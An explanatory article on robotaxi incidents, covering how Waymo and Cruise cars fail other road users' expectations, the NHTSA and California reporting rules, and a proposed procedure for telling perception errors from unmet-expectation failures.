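# What automated vehicle incident records reveal about AI violations of social expectations

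## Automated vehicles and the expectations of other road users

An automated vehicle is a vehicle whose software performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation under all conditions). At Level 3, a driver must be ready to take over when the system prompts them to (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025, *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*). A Level 4 system never prompts a driver to take over, but it works only under specific conditions, such as in one city or on certain kinds of road. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, are Level 4. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

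Automated vehicles can cause trouble without crashing, though public argument about them mostly concerns crashes. In *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, the motoring site Motor1 described a woman who pulled up behind two Waymos at a traffic light. When the light turned green, neither car moved. She spent 50 minutes behind them and finally called the police. The story seems to rest on her own account, but police have confirmed a similarly odd incident. On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line when the officers closed the gap.

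Events like these may have either of two causes, which need different fixes but can look identical to people on the street. The vehicle may have made a perception error, meaning that it failed to detect, classify or track something correctly. Or it may have registered the relevant facts well enough but still not acted as others could reasonably expect, which is called an "unmet-expectation failure" here.

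### The present scale of the service

By its own count, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week in mid-November 2026 (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). In February, it had been providing 400,000 a week across six metropolitan areas. By the end of October, it served 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and had about 4,000 cars. It wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

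Waymo's cars are concentrated in a few cities. The company does not publish exact fleet sizes by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reported Bloomberg's estimates in September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, compared with a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver.

California's figures are more reliable because they come from the state's utilities commission. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter. No rider was aboard for 47.9% of those miles, so if a car blocked a street during them, a police officer would have nobody inside to talk to.

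On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure. The department also pointed to a car that had tried to get around a police traffic break. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, Nusca reported, and for now the driverless service runs only on surface streets.

### From sensors to steering

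Engineers usually describe driving software as a chain of four tasks, which the computer repeats many times a second.

The first is perception. The software uses measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to detect objects, assign each one a class such as pedestrian or fire engine, and track it over time to estimate its speed and heading. It also detects the state of traffic lights and estimates the car's own position, often against a detailed map. The resulting description of the scene might include a cyclist 20 metres ahead, moving in the same direction as the car at 15 kilometres an hour.

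The software then predicts what each thing that might move will do over the next few seconds, typically as several possible paths with a probability for each. It might estimate a 70% chance that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait and a 30% chance that they will step out. Prediction is difficult because people react to the car, so a forecast of their behaviour depends partly on what the car is about to do.

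Planning is the choice of a path and a speed. In one common design the software generates many candidate trajectories, gives each a cost, and picks the cheapest. In simplified form, the cost of a trajectory τ is

J(τ) = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule-breaking + w₃ × delay + w₄ × discomfort

where the weights w express how much each item matters. Engineers set the weights by hand or derive them from recorded driving. They may also treat some items as absolute limits, which no saving elsewhere can buy off.

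Control, the last task, turns the chosen trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration, and corrects small deviations as the car moves. Some newer systems use one neural network for many of the tasks, which makes the tasks less distinct and makes it harder to tell afterwards which one went wrong.

Even when an automated vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly, its decision can fail at any later stage. The software may predict that a man chatting at the kerb is about to cross, and wait for him indefinitely. It may find no acceptable trajectory and default to stopping, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, even where a stopped car makes the situation worse. The control system can also contribute by braking more sharply than the plan required and startling the driver behind.

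Planning failures are the most interesting of these because they can occur even when every fact is available. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented such a case to 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, using a video and a written description. An automated car is taking a commuter to an important meeting on a road with solid double yellow lines, which no vehicle may cross. A cyclist ahead is travelling at half the car's speed. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

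A car that penalises rule-breaking heavily stays behind the cyclist while a queue forms, and one that penalises it less crosses the line. Better sensors would not help with this choice. The specialists consistently put safety first, but were flexible about the traffic rules, depending on context, and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other. From their answers, Suryana and colleagues built a framework that allows limited departures from the law where strict obedience would undermine more important values. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own professional contacts. The study is evidence of how experts reason about such a choice, but provides little evidence of what the drivers stuck in the queue would expect.

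The police traffic break is harder to classify. The software may have correctly identified the patrol cars as vehicles and the opening as free space, but had no representation of the fact that human drivers take a row of slow police cars as a signal to stay behind it. Whether that is a failure of perception or of decision depends on how much meaning perception is expected to include. New situations of this general kind keep arising as the service spreads, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

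### What others will do and what they ought to do

Calling a car's behavior "unexpected" is ambiguous. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work on social norms, especially *The Grammar of Society* (2006), helps to separate the meanings. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) applies that work to traffic.

An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do. It comes from experience, as when a driver who has seen people behave a certain way in a certain kind of situation for years infers that they will do so again. A normative expectation is a belief about what others ought to do. In Bicchieri's example, people may believe that others should cut a cake into equal parts because that is fair. Normative expectations are also reciprocal, so someone who expects other drivers to stop at a red light believes that they expect the same of her. Traffic is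 in effect a large anonymous crowd, and Bicchieri holds that in such a crowd, people who want to honour normative expectations must do so because they find them reasonable.

Normative and empirical expectations often coincide. Nearly everyone in the United States puts a baby in a car seat (98.8% of children under one, in a 2021 survey cited by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues), and nearly everyone thinks it right to do so. Speeding is the standard example of a conflict. Suppose the posted limit is 55 miles an hour and traffic normally flows at 65. The law requires drivers to keep to the limit, and other road users, at least officially, think they should. But a driver coming up from behind expects 65 from experience. An automated car can't meet both expectations, because keeping to the limit breaks the empirical one and driving at 65 breaks the normative one.

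Human drivers settle such conflicts case by case, mostly without noticing. Suryana and colleagues point out that a company has to settle them for its whole fleet, because the trade-off is built into every car's software.

The case for calling an event a failure is strongest when the vehicle departs from both what drivers usually do and what they ought to do. The two cars at the green light fit this description, since drivers do move off when the light changes and ought to, unless something is in the way. A robotaxi that draws complaints for driving at the speed limit has surprised people without wronging them.

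Sometimes road users have no settled norm. In one survey that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite, 19% of respondents thought hands-free phone calls at the wheel were dangerous, while 42% supported a law against them. Customs also vary by place, and a lane change that counts as cutting someone off in one region is necessary to get through traffic in another. Dong and colleagues allow for this variation by defining socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and complying with the social expectations of other road users, including local driving culture and informal rules. But their definition doesn't separate what people expect others to do from what they think others should do, as Bicchieri does, so it doesn't settle the case of the 55-mile-an-hour road.

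### Drivership

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call good driving "Drivership" and base it on normative expectations shared across society, so widespread speeding does not excuse a speeding robotaxi. Four of the paper's seven primary authors worked at Waymo, which develops automated vehicles, and the other three worked at universities. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how well any company's cars perform.

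The standard is limited by feasibility, since a good driver does what a driver ought to do and plausibly can do. The average passenger car needs about 132 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour, and a recent record was 86 feet, so nobody can demand a stop within 75 feet, however desirable it would be. This reasoning is harder to rely on when the limit lies in software. Braking limits are physical and outsiders can test them, but a car's developer knows far better than anyone else whether the car could feasibly recognise an officer's hand signal.

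The paper adds a third type, furtherance expectations, to Bicchieri's two. These are beliefs about what drivers could do to improve the whole road system, beyond what anyone now considers their duty. In the paper's example of a minor freeway collision, one might expect from experience that the other driver will flee, but think that both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder. Some researchers and police forces would prefer that both drivers take the next exit and stop there, if the cars still run, because this causes less congestion and lowers the risk of a second crash. Such a practice can become the norm over time.

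The framework also separates safety-centred behaviour, which directly affects the probability of an injury, from socially aware behaviour. Socially aware behaviour, such as not cutting in, has no clear or immediate effect on the risk of injury and has more to do with the customs of the road. A driver who is safe but discourteous can still show Drivership, but courtesy cannot make up for unsafe driving.

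Fraade-Blanar and colleagues compare the car with reference models, which are mathematical descriptions of a driver. One of them, NIEON, represents how quickly an unimpaired human with eyes on the hazard would respond. This benchmark is normative, since many real drivers are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Another model measures surprise, either by comparing what the car did with what others would have predicted or by tracking how much each new observation changes their belief about what the car will do next. A simple version of the first measure is −log₂ p, where p is the predicted probability of the observed action. An action with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10. These predictions are based on how vehicles have behaved in the past, so the measure follows empirical expectations even though the framework as a whole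 rests on normative ones. For example, a car that keeps to the speed limit on a road where most drivers exceed it could score badly.

The paper also considers common human violations a poor benchmark for how automated vehicles should follow traffic law. It rejects perfect obedience as a benchmark too, because drivers sometimes have to break a rule to avoid harm or to follow an officer's instructions. California's regulations already require a manufacturer to certify that its vehicle complies with the vehicle code except when a departure is necessary to enhance the safety of occupants or other road users. That exception would not obviously cover overtaking the cyclist to get someone to a meeting.

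The line between safety and social awareness is hard to draw for events like those at the green light. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish improper driving that carries a risk of harm from improper driving that carries none, and say that driving of the second kind may not be enough on its own to indicate a safety concern. This is sensible for a car that cuts in rudely. A car that stands still in front of an ambulance is harder to classify, because it touches nobody and any injury it causes comes later, through delay, to a patient who may be streets away. Because the definition stresses immediate injury risk, it would tend to treat such an event as a social matter, and a developer has some interest in that result. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has taken a sterner view. In July 2026 it said that it had found a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, and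 demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

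## How an event on the road becomes a public record

Regulators can find patterns in how driverless cars behave only if someone records the individual events. In the United States, the companies write most of the official reports, and until 2026 they usually had to report an event only if it involved a collision. Police officers, fire crews, transit staff, residents and journalists record other events, each for their own purposes.

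### The federal crash order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current version of the requirement, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to named companies that build or operate vehicles with automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), and to makers of Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver stays fully engaged.

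The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle counts as involved even if it hits nothing, as long as its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. If a robotaxi brakes for no visible reason and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi is involved in that crash. The order applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed over control at the last moment.

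A company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user (a group that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), or if an air bag deployed. For automated vehicles, but not Level 2 cars, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed towing. Reports of other automated vehicle crashes are due by the 15th of the following month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that sum, a company has to report only in certain circumstances, such as when its own vehicle was the only one involved. The previous version had a one-day deadline and a separate ten-day one, both of which NHTSA abolished in 2025, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained.

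The deadline for reporting a crash runs from when the company has "notice" of it. NHTSA defines notice broadly, so a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not verified it. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports. NHTSA issued the order in April 2025, and the duty to report ends three years later, in 2028, unless the agency extends it.

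NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, with a list of their limitations. One crash can appear several times, because companies file updates and because a car's maker and its operator may both report it, so counting rows overstates the number of crashes. The form records basic facts in fixed fields, and any explanation of the car's behavior would be in the free-text narrative.

### California's collision form

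California began collecting its own crash reports in 2014. Until the rules changed in 2026, a company testing automated vehicles there had ten days to report any collision on a public road that caused injury, death or property damage of any amount. The company used a three-page form called OL 316. The first page has the manufacturer's details, the time and place, and a diagram of the damage. The second has the other party's details and a narrative of the crash. The third has checkboxes for the weather, lighting, road surface, what each vehicle was doing before the crash, and the type of collision.

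The manufacturer fills in the form, and one of its representatives certifies it under penalty of perjury. A police report may be attached, but no one outside the company has to contribute. The company knows far more about the event than anyone else and has the most to lose from an unflattering account. Perjury law deters false statements better than it deters omissions. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, gave regulators an incomplete account of a serious crash in 2023.

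### What 970 collision forms contain

The largest recent study of these forms, *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), draws on 970 reports downloaded from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) website on April 4, 2026. The dated ones run from October 2014 to March 2026. Waymo filed 424 reports, Cruise 239 under two versions of its name, and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, 142.

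The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to read the forms. For each report, they opened a new ChatGPT conversation, gave the model its instructions, and uploaded the form with a list of 25 questions. One question was whether the automated vehicle was responsible for the collision. Most of the others concerned particular boxes or passages on the form. For three, the model had to look up the street online to find, among other things, the number of lanes and whether the street was likely to be busy at that hour. The model had to answer "NA" whenever its confidence was below 50%. A separate program with fixed rules then converted the answers into variables and sorted the crashes into scenarios.

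| Scenario | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle stopped and struck from behind | 266 | 27.4% |
| Other or ambiguous | 212 | 21.9% |
| Conflict with crossing traffic at an intersection | 180 | 18.6% |
| Lane change or merge | 156 | 16.1% |
| Kerbside or parked vehicle | 116 | 12.0% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 17 | 1.8% |
| Turn across another vehicle's path | 14 | 1.4% |
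| Low-speed stop or obstruction | 9 | 0.9% |

The other party was a vehicle in 901 cases. In 860 cases, there was no bad weather, poor visibility or unusual road surface. The coded blame fell on the other road user in 804 cases (82.9%) and on the automated vehicle in 136 (14.0%). These figures are weak evidence of who caused the crashes, because a model coded the blame from the manufacturer's written account. Alam and colleagues treat them as reported attribution.

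The study also measured how much detail the reports contain. The "coarse context" score, which is the proportion of broad facts available for a report, averaged 0.97. The "fine context" score, which is the same measure for details such as lane position, speed and direction of travel, averaged 0.48. The other vehicle's speed was missing in 87.9% of reports and its lane in 78.0%. Even for the automated vehicle, whose speed and position the company knows, the speed was missing in 75.6% and the lane in 76.5%.

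Both scores measure how often the process produced an answer, right or wrong. The fine score also includes items the model had to find online, so part of the shortfall comes from failed searches rather than the form. But the missing speeds and lanes are enough to establish the main finding, that the forms record what kind of crash happened much better than how it unfolded.

The researchers only partly checked the extraction. Before the main run, they tested their prompts on random samples of reports over several rounds, rewording the questions after reviewing the output. They kept the model's raw answers so that others could trace each variable back to them, and they ran automatic checks for contradictions. They did not compare the results with a set of reports that people had coded independently, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and the paper gives no error rate. The automatic checks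 found inconsistent information about the vehicles' movements in 686 of the 970 reports, which Alam and colleagues attribute to a mixture of mismatched fields, limits of their parsing program and real ambiguity in the reports. Without hand-coded reports, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The larger scenario counts are probably reliable as rough proportions, but small differences between categories could easily be due to errors.

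The 266 cars struck from behind are the most suggestive group for studying expectations. Alam and colleagues treat these crashes as cases where lawful driving may not match what other road users expect, since the driver behind may not foresee when or how hard the automated car will brake. That is plausible, but it can't be tested from the forms. Whether a stop was surprising depends on how fast both cars were going, how far apart they were and how long the front car had been standing still. For example, a car that has been waiting at a red light for 20 seconds did not stop unexpectedly, and the driver who hits it was probably looking elsewhere. Alam and colleagues recommend adding fields for lane position, relative motion, intersection layout and the intentions of road users.

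### A blocked ambulance leaves no crash report

Suppose a robotaxi stops in a narrow street in front of an ambulance on an emergency call and blocks it for four minutes, without any collision. The company does not have to report this to NHTSA, even if the delay harms the patient, because the federal order requires a physical impact and counts an injury only if it results from a crash. California's OL 316 form had the same gap, because it too was required only after a collision.

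Now suppose the ambulance scrapes a parked car while squeezing past and does $3,000 of damage. The robotaxi's operator has to file a report by the middle of the next month, because the robotaxi's stop allegedly contributed to an impact. The robotaxi did the same thing in both cases, but the database would list the second as minor property damage. The delay would appear, if at all, in the narrative.

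The absence of blocked ambulances from crash data is therefore no evidence that they are rare. The same is true of cars that sit through a green light, enter a closed street or ignore an officer's hand signal without hitting anything. According to the order, NHTSA will still consider information about incidents other than crashes and may open defect investigations because of them, but somebody else has to bring them to its attention.

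### California's new reports

On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules for automated vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) called them the most comprehensive in the nation. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the reporting duties for test vehicles, and a parallel article covers vehicles in commercial service, such as Waymo's robotaxis.

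For collisions, the rules replace the state's ten-day deadline with NHTSA's, and companies now send the DMV the full federal crash report as a data file. Companies must report serious crashes sooner, within five days. Reports of minor crashes can take more than six weeks, and some scrapes with less than $1,000 in damage no longer have to be reported. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply in California.

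Companies must also keep, for three years, the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The DMV may demand technical details about the event, which companies otherwise don't have to supply. These include the braking and steering commands that the software issued and camera footage marked with the objects it was tracking. Such material would often show whether a car failed to detect something or detected it and responded badly.

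The larger change is that several reports no longer depend on a collision:

| Report | What triggers it | Who files it, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person | Driverless test fleets monthly; commercial Level 4 and 5 fleets quarterly |
| System failure | A human takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Test fleets with a driver monthly; commercial Level 3 fleets quarterly |
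| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts the speed by 3 m/s or more, on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or higher | Test fleets monthly |

The system-failure reports replace California's older reports of disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving.

The immobilisation report comes closest to recording the failures that crash data miss. The company has to give the time, the coordinates, the speed limit, how many minutes the car was stopped, what it tried before someone intervened, and how the car was moved. It must also state whether the car blocked an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stood on rail tracks, and whether several cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres of each other. For commercial robotaxis, the California DMV requires the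 first report to cover the first full calendar quarter after the rules took effect, which would be July to September 2026 given their adoption at the end of April.

The definition is narrow, however. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department responded to companies' concerns by limiting immobilisations to vehicles operating without a driver and clarifying what counts as human intervention. The robotaxi that held up the ambulance for four minutes would not qualify because it drove off by itself, but it would have qualified if a firefighter had climbed in and driven it away. It is unclear whether a car qualifies when a remote assistant's advice gets it moving. The definition covers only cars that a person retrieves or drives, but the form lists a remote assistant's command as one way to remove a car. Two companies could interpret this differently and report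 very different totals for similar fleets.

The immobilisation report also has no field for the cause. A car that mistook steam for a wall and a car that recognised a fire engine but found no acceptable path around it would produce the same entry. The report records how many minutes the car was stopped, but not how long an ambulance had to wait for it.

The hard-braking report is more informative in this respect. It must include the type of object the system perceived as the reason to brake, such as another vehicle or something at the roadside, or state "no recognized object". It also gives the distance to the object and the closing speed. A reader could tell from these details whether a car braked hard for a real pedestrian or for nothing. But the rule applies to test fleets and excludes streets with speed limits below 35 miles an hour, where much city driving takes place. The rules for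 commercial service have no equivalent section.

The DMV also dropped a draft requirement that a company applying to change its driverless testing permit describe everything that contributed to each braking event and what it had done to fix the cause. It did so because collecting and reviewing these accounts by hand would take too much labour. That concern is reasonable for a large fleet, but written explanations are what an outsider would most need to tell a perception error from a poor decision.

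### Notices of noncompliance

Before July 2026, California police could cite a driverless car only for parking violations, because state traffic law applied to human drivers, according to the car news site AutoSpies (2026). In September 2025, for example, an officer in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and could not issue a ticket. The state had passed a law on the subject, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, but officers had to wait for the DMV's rules to put it into effect.

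Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation of the state vehicle code or a local traffic ordinance may issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, on the police news site Officer.com, this shifts responsibility from a nonexistent driver to the manufacturer. If the officer stops the car, they leave the notice with the registration and insurance papers or hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. Otherwise, they send it to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours.

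The notice must confirm that the automated system was engaged and give the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. The manufacturer then has 72 hours from receipt to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's behaviour seemed dangerous. The DMV can then demand sensor data, audio and video. The sections on the notice set no fine, but the DMV can use its power over permits to reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation.

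The notice has an advantage over the crash forms because an outsider writes it and no collision is necessary. But an officer has to see the event, and an ambulance crew can't issue a notice. The officer must also name a rule that the car appeared to break, so notices cover normative expectations that have become law and miss the informal ones. For example, a car that waits at a four-way stop while three drivers wave it through may annoy all of them without breaking a rule.

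For other events, the DMV can ask the company directly. Under the new rules, it may send a "preliminary information notice" about any incident after a credible report from a government agency, from the public or on a "publicly accessible platform", so a bystander's video can be enough. It may also ask the company to identify every other incident of the same type. The department could then count how often that type of incident has happened, though the count would not be public at first.

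### City logs, complaints and the press

Local agencies often hold the only written account of an event that involved no collision. San Francisco's fire crews have described encounters with robotaxis in their department's reports of unusual occurrences, and the city's transit agency has logged cases in which a stopped car held up a bus or train. Staff write these entries after a driverless car gets in the way of somebody's work. The entries are usually a few sentences long, and cities have no common form or deadline for them.

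Firefighters and transit controllers can report the consequences of an incident, such as an engine having to stop or a train running late, but they cannot see what the car's software detected, so their accounts are weak evidence of its cause. Whether an incident is recorded at all can also depend on whether a tired crew writes it up after a call. A rise in entries may mean that the cars are behaving worse, that more cars are on the road, or that a chief has told crews to start reporting.

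Austin, Texas, goes further and publishes its data. The city collects complaints from residents and reports from its police, fire and ambulance staff, and sorts them into categories such as blocking traffic, near misses and ignoring police directions. Its dataset covers much of what the crash order leaves out, including events that are merely annoying. But complaints are allegations, and a resident may report a car for doing something lawful and sensible. Several people may also report the same car, and most people who see something strange report nothing. California has a similar channel at state level. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a DMV web form for incidents, with fields for the date, place, make and model, licence plate and company.

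Press-based databases are one step further from the event. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where volunteers and editors collect news reports of harm involving AI systems and group them by incident. Sandhaus and colleagues mention other grassroots efforts, including a website that tracks deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system. These databases can include anything a journalist finds interesting, regardless of how much damage occurred or whether the company cooperates.

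These databases are skewed towards incidents that journalists find interesting. A robotaxi that drives into wet concrete will make the news in several countries, while one that blocks a bus for three minutes will not. Coverage also favours cities with many reporters and bystanders with phones. Some stories rest on one person's word, like the account of the woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos. The databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure exist, but not for estimating how common each kind is.

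### Redaction and reluctance to share

Even when a company files a complete report, the public may see only part of it. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three items on its crash form: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The agency doesn't have to accept a claim, and it asks companies to keep claims narrow. It treats everything else as public, on the grounds that police reports and crash databases already make such facts widely available.

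The three exceptions include the parts that matter most for an unmet-expectation failure. Suppose a robotaxi stopped in a junction because it could not interpret a police officer's gesture, and another car hit it. With the narrative removed, the entry would show a stationary car and a collision, and a reader could not tell this crash from one in which a car was hit while waiting at a red light.

California's new rules may make this problem worse. Alam and colleagues relied on the narratives in the OL 316 forms, which anyone could read. The DMV now receives the full federal report, but companies must also supply a version redacted to protect confidential business information, and the public may be able to request only that version. Companies must justify each redaction, but if they routinely treat narratives as confidential, outside researchers will learn less about crashes in California than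 they did before, while the state learns more.

Companies seldom publish more than the rules require. To find out why, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of automated vehicle companies who work with data on crashes and near-crashes. The interviews suggested that a lack of incentive explains this more than practical difficulties do. Collecting and labelling rare events is expensive, and the resulting dataset reveals a good deal about how a company's models and infrastructure work. Sharing could be contentious even between teams at the same company. The interviewees also tended to regard safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge for their employer.

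Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and employees don't necessarily know why their executives decide as they do. But the explanation fits what companies publish, which is plenty of ordinary driving data and very little about dangerous moments. Sandhaus and colleagues also find that the official alternatives to company data provide little detail. New European rules, for instance, require event data recorders in vehicles with higher levels of automation, but the recorders don't capture detailed information about location, trajectory or context.

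Their proposals try to separate the knowledge the public needs from the knowledge companies sell. Companies could describe a dangerous situation on a shared simulation platform, so that competitors could test their own software in it without seeing the original company's models. Universities could hold sensitive data as intermediaries, and regulators could specify more precisely which facts about a crash every developer must receive. This might work well for events with a clear physical layout, such as a lorry shedding its load on a bend. A blocked ambulance would be harder to describe usefully, because the description would have to include what the crew signalled, what a human driver would have understood and how long everyone waited. Much of that is in the fire department's log, while the company has the sensor data, and no current reporting rule requires anyone to combine them.

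## Telling an unmet expectation from a perception error

Deciding whether a car missed something or registered it and responded badly depends on where we say perception ends. Engineers have several schemes for classifying these errors, each with different boundaries.

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Reed (2022) proposed a scheme to Britain's Department for Transport for classifying automated vehicle errors, based on research into human drivers' mistakes. In a perception error, the vehicle doesn't detect the information it needs in time. In a decision error, it has the information but the software chooses the wrong action. In an action error, the software chooses the right action but the vehicle carries it out badly, for example because its brakes have overheated on a long descent. Reed counts misjudging where another road user is about to go as a perception error.

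*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) sorts the reasons that companies testing in California gave for disengagements in 2022 and 2023, and treats prediction as its own category. Prediction accounted for about 24% of the reports with a known cause, planning for 21% and perception for 17%. Counting prediction as perception, as Reed does, would make perception by far the largest category, at about 41%, without any change in the cars.

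Neither scheme directly covers what other people expected. One of Reed's examples of a decision error is braking so harshly before a junction that the vehicle behind may hit the car. Whether this braking is an error depends partly on what the driver behind had reason to expect.

### A procedure with four questions

The following procedure combines the engineers' distinction between perception and decision with Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation. The combination is original to this reference, and nobody has tested how consistently different people would apply the procedure.

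1. What was there?
2. What did the vehicle detect?
3. Would perfect perception have changed the manoeuvre?
4. Who expected something else, and was that expectation empirical, normative or both?

As far as possible, the evidence for what was there should come from sources outside the car, such as video, witnesses or the police. It should include only what a vehicle in that position could have seen or heard. For example, if a fire engine was still behind a building, failing to see it was not a perception error, though the car may have missed the siren.

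What the vehicle detected includes the class it gave each object, how well it tracked the object, and when it detected it, because a late detection can be as useless as none. Forecasts don't count as detections. A car that tracks a fire engine accurately but wrongly predicts that it will stop at a red light has still perceived it. The procedure follows Khan and colleagues in excluding forecasts because predicting whether the fire engine will stop depends on knowing how fire crews drive, and a sharper camera would not improve that prediction.

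The third question decides most cases. When the car's manoeuvre was unacceptable, would the software that chose it have chosen an acceptable one if given a correct description of the scene? A company can sometimes find out by replaying the event in simulation, but outsiders usually have to reason it out. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo already simulates what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over.

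| With perfect perception, the car would have… | Outcome |
|---|---|
| behaved acceptably | Perception error |
| done much the same thing | Unmet expectation |
| done better, but its decisions were also at fault | Mixed |
| (the evidence does not allow an answer) | Undeterminable |

The mixed category needs a limit, because nearly every perception error would do less harm in a slower, more timid car. An event counts as mixed if perfect perception would have removed only part of the problem, or if the car carried on despite signs that its perception was unreliable, such as when a person it was tracking suddenly disappeared.

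The question about expectations keeps the procedure from treating every surprise as a failure. If nobody could reasonably have expected the car to act differently, there is no failure to classify. Otherwise, the answer should identify who expected something different, since one manoeuvre can satisfy one road user and surprise another. A car that stops abruptly when it detects a siren does what the fire crew wants, but the driver behind may not be ready for it.

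### A Waymo waiting to turn right

*Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues, 2026) examines narratives of crashes involving Waymo and Cruise cars for violated expectations. In one crash, a Waymo was preparing to turn right at a red light, which drivers in the United States may generally do after stopping if the way is clear. It was yielding to cross-traffic when a passenger car touched its rear bumper at about 3 miles an hour.

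According to the narrative, there was traffic on the cross street and a car behind the Waymo. Since the Waymo was yielding, its software had presumably detected at least one crossing vehicle. But the narrative doesn't give that vehicle's distance or speed, which the third question depends on. If the vehicle was close, a car with perfect perception would have waited too. If it was far away and the software overestimated its speed, better perception would have let the Waymo complete its turn. The software may also have measured everything correctly but required a much larger gap than human drivers do, which would point to an unmet expectation.

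Only the driver behind might have expected something else. Someone waiting to turn right looks left for a gap and may roll forward on seeing one, assuming that the car in front has gone. That assumption would be an empirical expectation. It has little normative support, because the Waymo had to yield to cross-traffic and the driver behind had to avoid hitting the Waymo. Alternatively, the driver may have been looking at a phone and had no expectation.

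The narrative has too little detail to classify this event. If the traffic was close, the Waymo did nothing wrong and there is no failure to classify, but the narrative doesn't include how close the traffic was. A mention that the Waymo had started to turn and then stopped would make the narrative more informative, because a false start gives the driver behind a reason to move.

Andriola and colleagues use the narrative as an example of automated cars surprising people by being cautious. They base this reading on a group of turning crashes, most of them rear-end collisions, and such a pattern can support a conclusion that a single narrative can't. They also acknowledge that the narratives lack information about the automated car's hesitation and the human driver's response to it.

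### A Cruise car and a fire truck

In the other narrative, a driverless Cruise car was crossing an intersection on a green light when a fire truck with its emergency lights on entered and hit the car's passenger side. The quoted version leaves out the date and place, but the details match a collision at Turk and Polk streets in San Francisco on the night of August 17, 2023. CBS News' *Driverless robotaxi crashes with fire truck in San Francisco; Passenger injured* reports that a woman in the back seat bumped her head. She went to hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe. By the following night, Cruise had agreed to the California DMV's request to halve its driverless fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

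Andriola and colleagues infer that the car violated the truck crew's expectations. The narrative alone is weak evidence for this, because it omits what the car had detected and whether it tried to stop. Cruise provided some of the missing details the next day.

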